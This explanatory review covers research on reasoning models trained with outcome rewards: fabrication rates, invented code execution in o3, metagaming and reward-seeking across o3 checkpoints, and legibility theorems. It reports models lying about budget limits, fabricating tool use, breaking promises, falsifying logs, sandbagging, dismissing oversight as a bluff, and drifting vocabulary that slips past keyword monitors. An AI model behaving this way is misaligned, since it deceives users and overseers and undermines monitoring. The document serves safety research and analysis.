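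The summary results depend heavily on the judge. R1 did worse than V3 under every judge, by more than ten points with Vectara's detector but little more than one point with the language models. The detector found more unsupported content in o1's summaries than in GPT-4o's (2.4% against 1.5%), while all three pairs of language models found less. Vectara concluded that it was too early to say whether reasoning models in general hallucinate more.

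Part of the disagreement is about what counts as fabrication. In Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, R1 summarizes an article about a television show and calls the show South Korean, which is true but not in the article. In another summary it writes "cannabis" where the article mentions only "plants" from a grow house. Vectara calls such additions benign hallucinations. Five people reviewed 50 pairs of R1 and V3 summaries in which the detector had flagged only one of the two. They found unsupported content in 46 of R1's summaries, of which 33 were benign and 13 harmful, and in 19 of V3's, of which 7 were benign and 12 harmful. The pairs were not a random sample, and Vectara warns that the method may have inflated R1's share of benign cases. Even so, most of R1's excess in this sample consisted of true statements that didn't belong in a summary, which is more a failure to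 follow instructions than fabrication in the ordinary sense.

Vectara also had V3 summarize the articles from R1's reasoning traces. V3's rate was 3.3%, slightly lower than without the traces. R1 apparently invented little in its reasoning and made its additions when it wrote the summaries. *Reasoning or Not?* (2025) describes a single counterexample, a dialogue summary in which unsupported content seems to have passed from R1's reasoning into the summary.

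As with cheating, V3 is an imperfect baseline for R1. The helpfulness rewards in R1's training may also have encouraged it to add context that nobody asked for. Vectara suggests only that R1's training protocol might be responsible.

### Models trained with and without a supervised start

Yao and colleagues grouped twelve reasoning models by training method and compared them with earlier or non-reasoning versions. The four trained with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, including R1, improved on both SimpleQA and TriviaQA. The three trained with reinforcement learning alone got worse in five of six comparisons, and the largest drop was by Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. The five trained only to imitate a stronger model's traces also did worse on average.

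These figures measure accuracy, and a wrong answer isn't always a fabrication. Yao and colleagues used another model to examine the errors of DeepMath-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning alone. In about 15% of its TriviaQA errors, it was stuck repeating the same flawed reasoning, sometimes until it ran out of space without answering. They suspect that unstable training caused much of the decline. They didn't train any of the models, so differences in data, size and developer could also explain the pattern.

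A small change in parameters didn't guarantee a small change in behavior. On average, DeepMath-Zero's parameters moved less than 1% as far from their starting values as those of GLM-Z1-32B, a model from the group that improved, but DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA while GLM-Z1-32B gained almost three. The ratio of parameter changes is rough because the networks differ in size and design.

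Yao and colleagues also argue that the models trained by reinforcement learning alone lost internal information about their own uncertainty. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations, to predict whether the model would answer correctly. The published probe results deserve little weight because nine of the ten accuracy figures are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, which looks like a copying error. An accuracy of 15.5% is also implausible for a yes-or-no classifier, since reversing its predictions would make it right 84.5% of the time. In a separate, more credible test, Yao and colleagues asked each question ten times and checked how well the model's consistency predicted its correctness. Consistency became a worse predictor for DeepMath-Zero and a better one for GLM-Z1-32B.

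Reinforcement learning can also reduce false statements if they lower the reward. Chen and colleagues started with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and 45.0% of its claims were supported. Supervised fine-tuning on its own most accurate answers raised this to 55.9%, but partly by making the model say less. Reinforcement learning with a reward for factual precision and relevance then raised it to 68.1%, and the model gave more correct facts per answer than it had originally.

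The reward had to include relevance because the model otherwise learned to pad its answers with correct but irrelevant facts. When asked who Leon Wildes was in an early experiment, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding only precision and detail raised both scores, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 37% of the time.

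### Invented actions

The evidence on false claims about actions is thinner and consists mainly of case studies. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the nonprofit research lab Transluce tested a version of o3 that had no tools. The model often claimed to have run Python code, and when users challenged the results, it made up further details to defend the claim. In one conversation it said that it had run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT. Transluce found that OpenAI's reasoning models made false claims about running code more often than its GPT models did.

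Transluce offered several hypotheses about the cause. Some apply to any language model, such as a tendency to agree with a user who assumes that the model can run code. Others are specific to reasoning models. A reward for correct answers gives no credit for admitting that a task is impossible. A model trained with a code tool may keep behaving as if it had one when it doesn't. OpenAI's models also didn't see their earlier reasoning traces in later turns of a conversation, so a model asked how it reached an answer would have no record of the process and would have to say so or make something up. Transluce had no access to the training, so it couldn't test which of these was responsible.

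The discarded traces can't explain a false claim in the first reply, when the model has no earlier reasoning to lose. They are an appealing explanation for later fabrications because they don't require any change in the model's honesty.

Halstead and Westover propose that safety training may contribute to fabrication, separately from outcome-based training. They gave o3-mini code and told it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written and report the result. When these requests were difficult, the model often claimed success while its reasoning trace showed that it knew otherwise. The researchers explain how this could result from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of teaching a model to reason through its safety rules before it answers, and they suggest experiments to separate that explanation from others.

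Apollo Research tested o3 and o4-mini before release and found cases of deliberate false reporting. In one test described in OpenAI's system card, a model was told not to change its budget of 100 computing credits. It raised the budget to 500, and when an administrator asked about the unusual usage, it replied that it had stayed within the original limit. Apollo had strongly nudged the model to pursue a goal, so the test doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

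However, ordinary users complained about o3. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, thezvi quotes one who said o3 tried to slip fabricated information into his email drafts. Such complaints show that people noticed the problem outside tests, but not how common it was.

### Reasoning training or one generation of models?

This evidence doesn't support a general claim that reasoning training raises fabrication. On PersonQA, o1 fabricated about half as often as o3, although both had reasoning training. The claim also doesn't explain why R1 gave more correct short answers than V3, or why the language-model judges preferred o1's summaries to GPT-4o's.

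Experiments by Shi and colleagues show that outcome-based training on solvable problems made models, at least small ones, less willing to say that they didn't know. So the evidence is not only that some models released around early 2025 happened to fabricate more. Training made an existing behavior more common, since the models already guessed most of the time. The fall in refusals from 30% to 8% could require a KL divergence from the original model of as little as 0.15 nats per response.

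The evidence best supports the view that outcome rewards push a model toward guessing when they treat "I don't know" like a wrong answer, and that the effect on the finished model depends on what the rest of its training rewards. o3's higher fabrication rate on PersonQA is therefore unsurprising, but a larger share of such training is only one possible explanation. OpenAI could test this explanation by running PersonQA on checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning and counting abstentions separately from errors. Scores from later models are less useful because their developers had time to train against fabrication.

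## What changed across OpenAI o3's training checkpoints

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research have run other tests on checkpoints from a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed at capability and came before any safety training. They examined how often the model wrote about being tested, what some of its unusual words referred to, and how much its behavior depended on what it believed a grader wanted.

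Two checkpoints from one run differ only in the training between them, whereas o1 and o3 may also differ in pretraining data, size, example responses and safety training. A gradual rise across several checkpoints is also harder to attribute to chance than a gap between two models.

The checkpoints cover only part of o3's capability training, so the early checkpoint had probably already been through some reinforcement learning, and comparisons with it don't show how the base model behaved. The researchers report no parallel run with a different reward, so they can't separate the effect of outcome rewards from the effects of the particular tasks or growing skill. They also studied only one run, and another might have developed differently. Outsiders can't repeat the work because OpenAI hasn't released the checkpoints. Few transcripts are public, and the researchers say they cherry-picked many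 of those.

### Evaluation awareness and metagaming

The released o3 sometimes writes that a scenario looks like a test of alignment, and such remarks affect how often it misbehaves. To find out when in training this began, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*) examined the checkpoints' reasoning on alignment evaluations, which tempt a model to deceive, cheat or disobey. The share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over the training run.

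The run contained no alignment environments, so the model had not practiced on tests of this kind. On OpenAI's internal capability evaluations, which are sets of hard engineering tasks, the rate at which it called the task a test stayed at zero throughout, so it had not started to call everything a test.

The model's behavior clearly drifted within one run, although training may only have reweighted existing behavior, since the early checkpoint already wrote such remarks in one sample out of 50. A rise of this size could require a KL divergence from the early checkpoint of as little as 0.31 nats per response. The model doesn't seem to have become better at recognizing tests. In a note to OpenAI's copy of the post, Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that when they asked the model afterwards whether a transcript came from an evaluation or from real use, its accuracy did not improve significantly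 over the same period. The model may just have become more likely to raise the question unprompted.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the question "is this a test?" is too narrow to describe the model's reasoning. They call the broader behavior metagaming, a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it. A model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story. It can do this without asking whether the scenario is a test, for example by considering whether a monitor will catch a violation, and it can be wrong about what the grader rewards.

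Transcripts from the late checkpoint show why the researchers needed a wider term. In one, the model writes that a language model may be scoring how believable its answer is, and it calls the scoring system both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". In another, it reasons that nobody can check a private answer, writes "So we can lie", and then raises the concern that a hidden evaluation might compare its two answers. The researchers also tried steering, which pushes a network's internal activations toward or away from a concept, in this case evaluation as opposed to deployment. On some tests, pushing in either direction removed the misaligned actions, which would be odd if the model's behavior depended mainly on whether it thought it was being evaluated or deployed.

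Another language model read the reasoning traces and flagged metagaming. By this measure, metagaming rose on both the capability and alignment evaluations. Five of the alignment environments were then examined closely.

| Environment | Situation |
|---|---|
| Powerseeking Survey Falsification | The model fills in a private survey that affects what it may do in a later deployment, then has to give a copy to a safety board that rejects power-seeking answers |
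| Sandbagging QA (No Goal) | The model answers test questions after learning that a high score will have an unwelcome result, such as losing its chance of deployment |
| Impossible Coding Task | The model gets a software problem that it can't solve and can either admit this or falsely claim success |
| Log Falsification | The model has to record readings above a permitted limit and faces penalties if it does so honestly |
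| Prisoner's Dilemma | The model plays a repeated game in which it can deceive the other player to score higher |

In Log Falsification and Prisoner's Dilemma, the developer's instructions also push the model strongly toward a goal. By the late checkpoint, the model metagamed in 62.1% of samples on the Impossible Coding Task, 54.9% on Log Falsification and 23.5% on the sandbagging questions. Schoen and Nitishinskaya picked these five environments for technical reasons and see no principled reason to average across them, so separate rates are more useful than an average.

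The researchers used two versions of the sandbagging questions. In the standard version, they tell the model that it is being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold will block its deployment. In the second, scoring below the threshold will block it. Evaluation awareness grew over training only in the standard version, under each of the several definitions the researchers used. Both versions mention an evaluation, so the mention alone can't explain the growth. In the standard version, answering correctly conflicts with being deployed, while the second version gives the model no reason to hold back. The late checkpoint's additional reasoning about tests seems to appear mainly when a scenario contains a conflict like this.

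Longer reasoning doesn't explain the growth in metagaming either. A model that writes more has more chances to mention a grader, but in Log Falsification the metagaming rate climbed steadily while reasoning length stayed about the same.

The model searched its environment for a presumed grader more often as training went on. In the survey task, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended close to where it had started, even though the model reasoned more about oversight and considered a wider range of things that might earn reward. The late checkpoint falsified the logs in 95.2% of samples but underperformed on purpose in only 1.7% of the sandbagging samples, so frequent metagaming is a poor predictor of misbehavior.

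Some of these results favor the small-update argument. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no trace of the broad malice that appeared in models trained on insecure code, even with two sets of questions designed to bring it out. They also say that successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training environments during this part of the run, so rewarded cheating is unlikely to have caused the drift. More likely, thinking about what a grader will accept also helped the model on tasks it solved honestly, as selection models of reward-seeking would predict. Students often do better when they think about the examiner, and plenty of human text describes this.

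Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that more recent training runs also increased metagaming. They also saw more reasoning about the reward process when they gave further capability training to models that had already had safety training, although they haven't studied this in depth. Metagaming appears to be rare in ordinary use. They confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and 0.03% of assistant turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. Those samples came from different models, so the rates aren't comparable with each other or with the rates from tests built to provoke a conflict.

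### Strange words and shifted meanings

Some of the late checkpoint's traces are hard to follow because of their vocabulary. The model calls itself "Myself", writes that its overseers "can inspect vantage of conversation", and puts the words "makes illusions" in the middle of a sentence about its final reward.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for such words with a method from their earlier work on the same checkpoints. They compared how often each word appears in the reasoning traces with how often it appears in general web text, and picked out the extreme outliers. A word that made up one in a million words on the web and one in a thousand in the traces would have a ratio of 1,000. Words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows", which sometimes appear in degenerate stretches of reasoning, are relatively easy to spot.

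Showing that reinforcement learning made a word common requires comparing the model's writing with its own writing from earlier in training. A high ratio relative to web text isn't enough, since a chess book also uses "bishop" far more often than the web does.

For each checkpoint, the researchers measured how often the model used "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in the five environments, and how often these words referred to something outside the scenario, such as a scoreboard that supposedly tracks the model's own performance rather than one that belongs to a game in the scenario. Apart from "reward", these are ordinary words, and it took extensive manual review to notice that the model was using them in a special sense. Early in the run the model rarely used these words. Later it used them more, and a larger share of the uses referred to something outside the scenario.

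The second change is semantic drift, a shift in what a word means in the model's traces. The drift is mild compared with a private code. "Watchers" is a natural metaphor for people who may be monitoring a conversation, and someone who reads the whole trace can usually guess what it means. But a monitor that searched traces for words like "grader" or "evaluation" would miss more and more of the relevant passages as training went on, and its count might fall while the behavior became more common.

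"Redwood" may be a similar case. METR noticed that when GPT-5 correctly suspected an evaluation, it sometimes attributed the evaluation to the wrong organization, such as Redwood Research. In the five environments, the o3 checkpoint wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", and it used the name loosely for things connected with deception, evaluation or alignment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't say whether this use grew during the run, so the association could equally have come from pretraining.

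The strange vocabulary first became widely known from the released o3, whose reasoning can break down into repetitive loops such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". In the comments on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a follow-up post about the same checkpoints, someone who appears to be its author says that the loops are relatively infrequent at the end of capability training, and that the additional illegibility in the final o3 was "seemingly introduced by alignment training". This corrects the natural assumption that heavy reinforcement learning on outcomes caused both the loops and the odd terms.

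The odd vocabulary therefore seems to have two sources. The special senses of "watchers" and "scoreboard" were already present before safety training, so they are evidence about capability-focused reinforcement learning. Most of the looping appeared later, so it is evidence about what OpenAI did after that. The released o3's loops are therefore probably the wrong evidence to cite in the dispute over whether outcome rewards make reasoning illegible by default. There are no rates in the comment, however, and safety training may not be the only change to the model between the late checkpoint and its release.

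### A stray hint about reward

The model often identified an alignment test correctly, reasoned about it at length, and still chose the misaligned action. This conflicted with the researchers' assumption, when they first noticed the rise in evaluation awareness, that the model was trying to work out whether a scenario was real. They therefore built an environment so simple that there is little reason to ask whether it is real.

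In this environment, a direct instruction conflicts with a hint about reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the user asks for a random odd number, but metadata that seems to have been included in the prompt by accident mentions a grader that rewards even numbers. A late checkpoint reasons that it should output an even number and answers 4. The gaming rate is the share of responses in which the model follows the hint.

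The late checkpoint gamed more often than the early one under every wording of the instructions the researchers used, though the wording had a large effect on how often the models gamed. It also gamed more often than the released o3, whose later training had either reduced the gaming or hidden it.

To test whether the model followed such a conspicuous hint only because it assumed that everything in a prompt was there for a reason, the researchers renamed the field. The model ignored the hint when the name suggested something undesirable, such as "cost" or "loss", and became more likely over the course of training to follow it when the name was "score" or "grade". So the model was responding to what the number meant, not just its presence. The researchers also wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. By the end of capability training, the model would decode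 the hint entirely within its reasoning and then follow it.

Confusion about the instructions doesn't seem to explain why the late checkpoint followed the hint. The researchers told it, in increasingly emphatic terms, that following the hint would be misaligned and that they didn't want it to, and it still sometimes did. They then added that a certain percentage of responses would be checked for compliance. The model was somewhat sensitive to the percentage but sometimes followed the hint even when a check was almost certain. It also didn't stop completely when the prompt said that a human would read the reasoning behind any violation. In some traces, it decided that the threat was a bluff because the dataset was too large for anyone to review.

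The model's motives are harder to determine. The researchers warn against assuming that a model acts as if every statement in a prompt were true, and the late checkpoint considered nearly every possible interpretation, often several times. In the comments, one reader argued that only a model that cares about reward on the task at hand would take it so openly, because a schemer would avoid giving itself away. The apparent author replied that the model had only been through capability training, so it had no reason to hide its behavior, and that the right conclusion was "we can't tell what it is".

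That reply seems right for an experiment this small. The results in this environment show that the model became more drawn to anything labeled as reward during the run, and that it could follow that label over a plain instruction. They don't show that the model had a goal it would pursue in other settings.

### Opposite beliefs about the grader

A model that obeys a hint in its prompt may only be guessing what the prompt's writer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, removed the hint and instead changed what the model had learned about its grader. They count a model as reward-seeking to the degree that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior, even if it never writes about those beliefs. The grader can be a program that scores training attempts, the judge in an evaluation, or a monitor after release.

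The experiments used synthetic document fine-tuning to change the model's beliefs. This method trains a model on invented documents, such as news articles, papers and meeting transcripts, that all treat some claim as true. Unlike supervised fine-tuning on example responses, it gives the model no behavior to copy. The claims in the first experiments concerned choices of Python style where neither option is more correct, such as building a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with an ordinary loop. One document is the script of a code-review video in which an engineer explains that OpenAI's graders reward comprehensions. In another, OpenAI's leadership insists on double quotation marks as a matter of values.

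A single belief would not be enough. In preliminary tests, a model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favored comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree, and wrote comprehensions. A model that learns what the grader likes might similarly infer that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore made the grader disagree with someone else. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers a style f and another authority D prefers the opposite, and a second copy on the reverse. If R is how often a copy uses style f, the measure is

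gap = R(grader prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, D prefers f)

The gap is large and positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows D, and near zero for one that ignores both. D was either LLM users, OpenAI's leadership, or, as a control, a fictional EU law on code clarity. The researchers mostly report the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a rate p, because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

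They applied this to four checkpoints from o3's capability run. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three style choices and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the early and late checkpoints against all three of the other authorities. In pairs without the grader, such as users and EU law, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The model was therefore not becoming more responsive to authorities in general.

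The increase is an average, and results varied by task. They showed a clear increase on short Python problems but were mixed on two of the four original sets of tasks. On coding tasks that came with an ethical dilemma, the preference for the grader over users more likely fell than rose. Højmark and colleagues don't know why.

### The 87% and 9% rates

They then replaced the style choices with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The test was a coding task in which the model needed a file-editing tool but could get the necessary rights only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. The table shows how often the model made the promise and then broke it.

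| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. A second test, which tempts the model to falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small gap early and a large one late.

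The percentages don't measure how often the model lies in ordinary use, because the scenario forces a choice between the promise and the task, the checkpoints had no safety training, and the model had just been fine-tuned on thousands of documents about what a grader rewards. The documents also seem to have made honesty more prominent in general, since both versions pushed the early checkpoint's rate well below its level before fine-tuning. The difference between the two columns is therefore more informative than any single rate.

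The late checkpoint broke its promise nearly as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewards completion, so it may already have been acting as if completion was what counted. The 9% rate is more revealing, because in that condition the model kept its promise, as the grader rewarded, even though OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. Such a model would look honest in any test it expected to reward honesty, and the result would be little evidence of how it behaves when it expects something else to be rewarded.

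In one transcript, the model recalls, as if from a document, that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It considers that the right answer might be to report that it can't do the task honestly. Then it reasons that the grader's unit tests would fail and that it wants to complete the task. It writes "This is explicit deception", makes the promise, and breaks it without telling the user. The researchers picked this transcript because it is so explicit.

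During the training run, the grader gained more influence over whether the model was honest. This change is difficult to see in rates of behavior alone. The early checkpoint also broke its promise well over 40% of the time before the fine-tuning, so the late checkpoint's dishonesty was not of a new kind. Someone could predict from the base model's dispositions that a model will sometimes break a promise to finish a job, and still fail to predict what would make it stop.

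### How far to trust the measurement

For each of the three rivals, Højmark and colleagues estimate a probability of 1.000, to three decimal places, that the average gap in favor of the grader grew. This accounts only for randomness in the sampled answers. Each rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy, and another copy trained on a different selection of documents would behave a little differently. When they trained five copies of a smaller open model in one setting, the rates varied by four to six points. Those copies shared more than 80% of their documents, so the real variation is probably larger, but it would have to be many times larger to explain the difference between 16 and 78 points.

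The late checkpoint might also be better at using what it has read. All four checkpoints could say what the grader preferred when asked directly, but on the coding tasks, later checkpoints mentioned the documents' claims more often in their reasoning, and nearly all the mentions concerned the grader. Among the longest traces on ten of the task sets, the share with such mentions rose from about 1% to 11%. The researchers repeated their analysis using only responses that recalled the claims correctly, and the gap still grew on average. This check is weak because it discarded about 99% or more of the early checkpoint's responses on each of those ten sets. Part of the growth may therefore come from later checkpoints thinking of graders more readily, although that is arguably part of reward-seeking.

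The researchers validated the method on models whose leanings they knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one each to please the grader, users and the leadership. The method usually identified the right one, but it had trouble with the copy trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They had a better test in two models that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning on coding problems where editing the tests earned reward. On one style choice, the average gap in favor of the grader rose with this training from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b learned to hack more strongly than Kimi K2.5. Because each comparison is between the same model with and without a particular kind of reinforcement learning, the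 results are good evidence that such training can increase reward-seeking.

Højmark and colleagues also ran the experiment without fine-tuning, stating the conflicting preferences directly in the prompt, and got a different result. Both checkpoints sided with the grader, but the early checkpoint often did so more strongly. When the conflict appeared in the system or developer instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gap. When it appeared in the user's message, the gap between grader and users grew from 56 points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the later one, while the gap between grader and leadership stayed at about 50. Five other prompt-based tests were also inconclusive.

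The researchers attribute the prompt-based result to metagaming. The late checkpoint is more likely to treat an explicit conflict as a test and to reason at length about what the tester wants, so its answer depends less on the stated preference. It also follows instructions less reliably in general. Both explanations are plausible, but part of the argument is circular, because the researchers rejected the prompt-based measure partly for failing to show an increase they already expected. They also say they had to adjust the fine-tuning recipe extensively before it gave reliable results. The best reason to prefer the document-based measure is that the Redwood models, which another group trained, behaved as predicted.

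Counting the statements about graders in the traces would not have revealed the change either. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints both wrote about satisfying a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at a grader in 39% to 42%. The late checkpoint did search more often for grading files.

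## Whether outcome rewards alone make reasoning hard to read

The o3 checkpoints come from one OpenAI run whose tasks and rewards outsiders can't inspect, so the drift in their vocabulary could be peculiar to OpenAI's training. In an October 2026 paper, Sullivan and Koller propose a general cause. They argue that when the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning trace, the trace's language can drift, and that it does drift when a model has to learn something its base model couldn't do.

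### Drift as distance from human language

Sullivan and Koller imagine a fixed distribution of human language, H, which gives a probability to every pair of a trace z and an answer y for a prompt x. A model's language drift is its average KL divergence from H:

LD(π) = E_x [ KL( H(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) ) ]

Drift is averaged over text people would write, because human language, H, comes first in the formula. It is large when the model has become very unlikely to write such text. Nobody can compute H, but the proofs assume only that it exists and gives every possible text a nonzero probability.

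Drift measured this way is a poor guide to whether a person could follow a trace. A model that writes meaningless strings 99% of the time and otherwise writes exactly as people do has a drift of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The clear writer from the earlier example, with 50 fixed choices of synonym, has a drift of about 81 nats, even if it departs from each choice 1% of the time.

### The three theorems

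The theorems treat a training run as a sequence of models in which each must score at least as well as the one before. The score is the fit to the example traces and answers in supervised fine-tuning, and the average reward in reinforcement learning.

According to the first theorem, reinforcement learning permits unlimited drift for any starting model and any problems. The proof uses a hypothetical model that always gives the most likely correct answer, but only after writing the trace that people would be least likely to write. It mixes this model with the starting model and steadily reduces the starting model's share. Reward never falls, because the hypothetical model's answers are the best possible, but the probability of every ordinary human trace shrinks toward zero.

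The second theorem states that drift under supervised fine-tuning has a finite limit. The examples include traces, so a model that stopped writing anything like them would fit the data worse than when it started. But the limit can be enormous, because its formula includes the largest ratio between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the example data. If a single 256-token text is twice as likely per token in human language as in the example data, that ratio is at least 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. The limit is then at least roughly that many nats, far more than any real model would drift.

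According to the third theorem, any limit on drift also limits reward. A model with a perfect score never gives a wrong answer. People sometimes do, so H assigns wrong answers some probability, which puts the perfect model infinitely far from H. Mixing a perfect model into the best model within any given limit raises the reward, so the mixture must exceed that limit. Sullivan and Koller conclude that, at the frontier, developers can't make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance.

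### Why "permits" is not "produces"

Under the third theorem, growing certainty about the right answer counts as language drift. Suppose people solve a problem 90% of the time, and a model solves it 99.9% of the time while writing the same kinds of traces that people write when they are right. Its drift is 0.37 nats. If it improves to one error in a million, its drift is 1.06 nats. Each further tenfold cut in errors adds 0.23 nats, without limit, even though every trace could be easy to read. With drift capped at 1.06 nats, this model would still get one answer in a million wrong. The theorem shows that a cap lowers accuracy, but Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they don't know by how much in practice.

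They defend counting such cases as drift. On a problem that most people get wrong, most human traces contain mistakes. If a model kept writing those traces but followed them with correct answers, the traces would no longer mean what they used to. That is true, but the model could instead write the rare correct human traces more often. The definition would also count a mathematician as drifting from human language for writing a clear proof that most people couldn't find.

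The first theorem covers any sequence of models whose reward never falls, including sequences that no training algorithm would follow. In the proof, a "run" can jump from the starting model to the blend in one step. Real training moves in small steps and, because of the sampling limit, would rarely reinforce the trace that people are least likely to write. Sullivan and Koller themselves concede that outcome-based reinforcement learning allows drift to arise but doesn't in itself cause it, and they cite *RL's Razor*, which proposes that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the base model.

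*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies a different behavior, switching to another tool after repeated failures, but it suggests how often a model must already do something before training can spread it. Outcome-based training made models decisive about switching where they had previously hedged. But when switching was rare in the text they had learned from, training made it rarer still. A group of attempts at a problem can reinforce switching only if the model switches and succeeds in at least one of them. If a run could expect about 35 such groups, switching had about an even chance of spreading.

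Nobody has tested whether that number applies to ways of writing. If it did, a run as long as R1-Zero's would reach 35 groups for a phrasing that appeared in one successful trace in about 150,000, so only text that the model hardly ever writes would be too rare to spread. But switching tools helped the models succeed, whereas a phrase that makes no difference to the answer would have to spread by luck or by association with something useful.

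### Novel and familiar tasks

Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis is narrower than their theorems. They propose that a model's language drifts as a side effect of finding new ways to solve problems. If the base model can already solve a task, training only has to make its existing solutions more frequent, so its language should change little.

The researchers tested this with three small base models on GSM8K, a set of grade school word problems. These easy problems stood in for frontier ones because two of the models did so poorly on them. The researchers trained each model in two ways, by outcome-based reinforcement learning and by supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's worked solutions, and ran each version with five random seeds, for 30 runs in total.

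The researchers estimated how familiar the task was by counting how often each base model already gave the right answer. Base models tend to generate further questions after answering, so they scored the first answer as well as the last. A model whose first answer is often right mostly needs to learn to stop after giving it.

They couldn't measure drift directly, so they measured how well other models could follow the traces. Three small instruction-tuned models read the first 0% to 90% of a trace, without seeing the question, and guessed the trace's final answer. A guess counted as correct if it matched that answer, even if the answer itself was wrong. In the table, a negative gap means readers followed the reinforced model's traces less well than the supervised model's. For the last column, the readers were the other four runs of the same model with the same training method.

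| Model | Base, first answer right | Base, last answer right | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning | Gap, outside readers | Gap, sibling runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6% | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2% | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41% | 20% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

The two answer columns for the base models don't overlap, so they can be added, which means Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems. Around two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop, and its reinforced traces were as easy to follow as its supervised ones. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn, and their reinforced traces were harder to follow. The pattern held when the researchers compared checkpoints with similar accuracy.

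These results fit the hypothesis, but the task was familiar to only one of the three models, Qwen, which also differs from the other two in other ways. The experiment also compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning rather than with the base model. Training on worked solutions may have made the supervised models' traces easier to follow than the base models', in which case reinforcement learning need not have made traces any harder to follow.

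"Novel" is also a strong word for what Llama learned. Its reinforcement learning used groups of 64 or 128 attempts because successes were rare, so the base model produced the successes that training then reinforced. The increase from 8% to 23% could require as little as 0.11 nats and may be reweighting of the kind the small-update argument predicts.

The gaps are areas between two curves, and the table lists them without a scale. If the whole trace counted as one unit, Qwen's 0.56 would mean an average gap of more than 60 percentage points, which is implausible because readers can rarely guess an answer from the first half of a trace. If each tenth of the trace counted as one unit, which seems more likely, Llama's −0.24 would mean an average gap of under three points.

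The sample traces suggest a mild effect too. When asked about a dog groomer who charges $100, the reinforced Llama wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100". On another problem, it reached the right answer by writing that 2 − 25 = 23. It also tended to restate each quantity in full before using it. The writing is careless but easy to follow, and Sullivan and Koller agree that it isn't as illegible as the reasoning of some frontier models.

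The traces did affect the answers. When the researchers replaced a trace with one written for a different question, the probability of the original answer fell by roughly 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the model.

The claim that every reinforcement learning run drifts in its own direction is based on the sibling result. The reinforced Llama and Gemma runs were worse at reading each other's traces than the supervised runs were. But all five supervised runs of a model had imitated the same worked solutions, so they should be good at predicting each other even if no reinforced run developed habits of its own. By contrast, reinforced Qwen runs read each other much better than supervised ones did. Sullivan and Koller reasonably warn that a model trained on the same tasks as another may not be a reliable monitor of its reasoning, but this experiment gives the warning only modest support.

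They also cite Jose's study as evidence that illegible text can be useful to the model that writes it, but don't mention the later re-run in which R1's gibberish disappeared on another host. Their other frontier example, a few garbled lines that METR found in GPT-5's reasoning, doesn't have this problem.

### Attempts to make reasoning illegible on purpose

If outcome rewards readily produced a private code, researchers should be able to create one deliberately. A team in the Fall 2025 round of SPAR, an AI safety research program, tried this and reports mixed success in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*. The team applied reinforcement learning to two small models distilled from R1, using GSM8K and a harder set of math problems, and added various pressures that might push the models' reasoning away from English.

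| Added pressure | Effect on the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature of 1.5 and a bonus for unpredictable text | Nonsense tokens between readable steps | Stable or rising |
| The same, with a lower temperature (such as 1.3) or no bonus | Little or no strangeness | Not reported |
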